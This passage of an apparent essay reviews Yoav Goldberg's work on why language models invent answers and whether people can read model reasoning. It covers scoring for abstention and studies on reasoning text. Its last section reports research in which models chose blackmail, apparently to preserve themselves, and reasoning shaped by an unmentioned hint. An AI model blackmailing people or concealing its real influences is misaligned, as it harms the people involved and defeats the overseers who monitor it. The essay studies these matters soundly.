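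Yudkowsky also concludes that a system trained on a task so unlike a human life would probably not think as people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) offers a small piece of evidence for this. As models get better at predicting words, their predictions at first match data on human reading more closely, but past a certain point the match gets worse. This evidence is about how predictable words are to readers, which is far from the goals in the doom argument's fourth premise. Goldberg had readily accepted in 2023 that models differ from people, and he did not think this prevented researchers from learning about language from models. The difference would matter more in a system that people had put in charge of something.

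### His remarks on Bluesky

Goldberg is similarly impatient with arguments over words in his later posts. On 16 November 2025 he wrote that "in-context learning", a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the user's request, is clearly not learning, because the effect does not last. He still called it generalisation from examples, found that "very cool", and asked for a better name. In June he had granted that agents are software around language models and moved on to the engineering that was missing. An agent's surrounding software matters as much as its model. That software can give the model today's date, run a calculation or search an archive, so several of the limits from 2023 now depend partly on how well people build it.

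In an undated post pinned above these on his profile, Goldberg writes that looking at deep learning through natural language processing, his own field, used to broaden his thinking, but that looking at large language models this way is "mostly limiting". He gives no reasons. He took this approach in his 2023 essay, where he judged the models mainly by how well they handled language, so he may no longer consider the essay's list the best place to look for their limits.

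## His work on why models mislead their users

Goldberg wrote in the January 2023 essay that models do not really "know what they know", a limit that has lasted better than the one on mathematics. He granted that human feedback had taught ChatGPT to treat some questions with caution, perhaps because the model had picked up how thoroughly its training data covered a topic. But the caution came only at the start of an answer. Once the model began to answer instead of refusing, it would make things up, even about subjects it had just said it knew nothing about.

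### Why imitation can teach a model to invent

Three months later, in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) asked why developers use reinforcement learning when they could use supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers that people have written. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, is harder because human scorers are slow and expensive, and because one score for a whole answer does not show which words raised or lowered it. The method had interested him little in January, but in April he concluded that truthful answers require something like it.

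He starts with two weaker arguments. The first is that supervised training penalises a model for wording a correct answer differently. This did not convince him, because supervised training works well in practice. He gives more weight to the second, which comes from learning theory. A teacher who only shows examples can mislead a learner by leaving some out, but a learner who can ask "is this right?" will discover the gap if the teacher answers truthfully.

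The main argument, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, concerns questions that a model has to answer from what it has stored, not tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. To take an invented example, suppose the training set includes a question about where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, with the right town as the answer. If the model has already stored that fact, the example strengthens a useful habit of retrieving facts. If it has not, the model may memorise the question and answer, which does little harm or good, or it may learn to answer any question of this form with a plausible town. The model can therefore learn to invent answers even when every answer in the training set is true, because the people who wrote them cannot see what it has stored.

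When a scorer grades a model's own answers, invented answers are usually wrong and lose points, so over time the model does better by relying on stored facts or abstaining. Goldberg applied the same reasoning to developers who trained open models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The open model and the OpenAI model have stored different facts, so the open model learns to invent some answers and to decline some questions it could have answered.

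He says this argument "provably holds", which is too strong, because the essay contains no formal proof and how far a model generalises from unfamiliar facts is a question for experiments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) partly supports him, citing a 2024 study in which training on new facts at first reduced made-up answers and later increased them. Developers could also question a model beforehand and use "I don't know" as the training answer wherever it fails. But someone has to score the model's answers, and Goldberg counts any method with an external score as reinforcement learning. That broad definition makes his claim easier to defend, but it also gives developers less guidance about which technique to use.

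### How to score "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with supervised examples first and then switching to reinforcement learning. This could make the model decline to answer too often. As a possible remedy, he proposes very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors, but he warns that this is hard to get right.

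He gave no figures, so the following ones are only an illustration. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0 and a wrong answer score −3. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3

This is above zero only when *p* exceeds 75%.

| Chance of being right | Average score if errors cost 3 | Average score if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
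| 10% | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A small reward for abstaining makes the model more cautious. If abstaining earns 0.2 points, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

The scorer also has to recognise a correct answer. Goldberg proposed using another model to compare the first model's answer with one that a person had written. Comparing two texts does not depend on stored facts, so supervised training is enough to teach a model to do it. The method still needs the human answer to be reliable.

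### Why models still invent answers

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, find an earlier cause than Goldberg did. They prove that under fairly general conditions a model will produce errors after pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, even if that text contains no mistakes. Producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and a model's error rate at the first task is at least roughly twice its error rate at the second. Some errors are unavoidable at this stage because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a standard estimate of how much the data missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts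 wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Later training could remove these errors. A program that answered only from a fixed list or with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues think models keep inventing answers largely because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This qualifies Goldberg's optimism about reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to abstain only if wrong answers score lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At 75% this gives the penalty of 3 used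 above, although the paper misprints it as 2.

They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often they were right, but afterwards they matched less well. So a model can hold more information about its own reliability than Goldberg's January essay suggested, and the wrong kind of scoring can damage that information.

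Leading models now make up answers less than they used to, but still do so often. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but not refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0. In early results, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best had 13. More recent standings from Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, so when it lacked the right answer it was about twice as likely to give a wrong one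 as to abstain. The questions are hard, so these rates do not carry over to everyday use.

A model that rarely invents answers may still know little. In slightly older standings from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of invention, at 1%. It probably declined nearly every question it could not answer, which is the excessive caution Goldberg had worried about.

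### Can people follow a model's reasoning?

Besides inventing answers, a model can mislead people about itself through its reasoning text, even when its answer is correct. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. Readers who get this wrong cannot use the text to explain how the model reached its answer. Mosh Levy conceived and ran the study and wrote the paper. Goldberg advised on the design and analysis and edited the paper.

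The researchers used 30 reasoning texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence from a text and had the model write a later sentence again, with randomness switched off. Another model rated how similar the old and new versions were. The deleted sentence counted as an influence if the versions differed greatly in meaning, and not if they were nearly the same. The researchers discarded the cases in between. They also checked 200 ratings by hand and found no errors.

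Participants then answered 50 questions, each time picking the one earlier sentence, out of four, that had influenced the target sentence. They also saw how the target would have begun without that earlier sentence. One problem was to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence gives the length of each sprint. The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that contains the sprint length.

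The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Participants averaged 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the majority answer was right 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

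Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts, well above chance, and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. The lower score suggests that the Qwen-3 texts pointed readers to the wrong sentences. Because the two scores differ so much, the overall average may be a poor guide to other models.

The deletion method has a weakness too. If a sentence repeats something from the problem, the model can get it from the problem instead, and deletion will show no influence. The test therefore measures whether the model needs a sentence, and a model may use sentences it doesn't need. A changed target may also mean only that the model took its steps in a different order. Levy and colleagues note that they used only easy mathematics and two models, and asked about one direct influence at a time.

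In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to studying one text and editing it artificially. When they inserted sentences that a model would not have written at that point, the effects on its decisions were small and unstable, and smaller than the effects of sentences the model had produced there. They recommend regenerating the rest of the text many times and comparing the outcomes. They tested insertions, but a deletion can also leave a text that the model would never have written.

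The closest later test, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), replaced human readers with AI judges. It used this kind of regeneration to measure how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible mistake looked equally important, but only one changed the chance, raising it from about 52% to 94%. On a scale that allows for measurement noise, the best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the achievable score. Judges trained for the task reached about half when the solution was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right. This supports Levy and colleagues' main finding with a better measure, though it did not test people. Du and colleagues also found that solutions to easy problems were less likely to contain a step that mattered much. One of their easy sets was the one Levy and colleagues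 had used, so harder problems might have given the human readers more to find.

Reasoning text can still help people check an answer, which is a different task. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who also saw the reasoning text accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answers. The study's accuracy figures imply that the two groups accepted wrong answers at similar rates, about 55% and 53%. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but with 25 people per group these figures do not establish that. People shown arguments for and against the answer did better, accepting about 47% of the wrong answers. In a study of 50 people, *Do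 Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), participants preferred reasoning organised into plans or subproblems but found errors better in plain step-by-step text.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues explain how a text can help a model and still mislead a reader. They imagine a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board must hold whatever the person needs next, but it doesn't have to show their thinking, and some notes may make sense only to them. A model's reasoning text has the same role, because it is all that passes from one round of computation to the next. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models trained on reasoning from unrelated problems never wrote a valid chain of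 steps but still answered 82% of problems of familiar types correctly. The paper cautions that the models may still have done useful reasoning internally.

### Reasoning text as evidence of hidden goals

The 2025 study is about arithmetic, so applying it to the risk debate requires inference. If readers misjudge which sentences influence a model, an alarming quotation from its reasoning is weaker evidence of a hidden goal than it seems. Macar and colleagues tested such quotations in a scenario where models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that set out a plan had more. This casts doubt on the stated motive, but the behaviour is no safer, because the models still chose blackmail.

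Reasoning text that mentions no such motive is also less reassuring than it might seem. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 reasoning texts that ended in that answer but never mentioned the professor. They then removed the hint and gave the same model increasingly long portions of each text. The more it received, the more often it chose the wrong answer. The hint had shaped the reasoning throughout without appearing in it. A hidden goal might do the same, although a hint about one exam question is a much simpler influence.

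Overseers can still use reasoning text as a warning. If a model writes out a plan for blackmail, they can stop it before it acts, even if they don't know why it made the plan.
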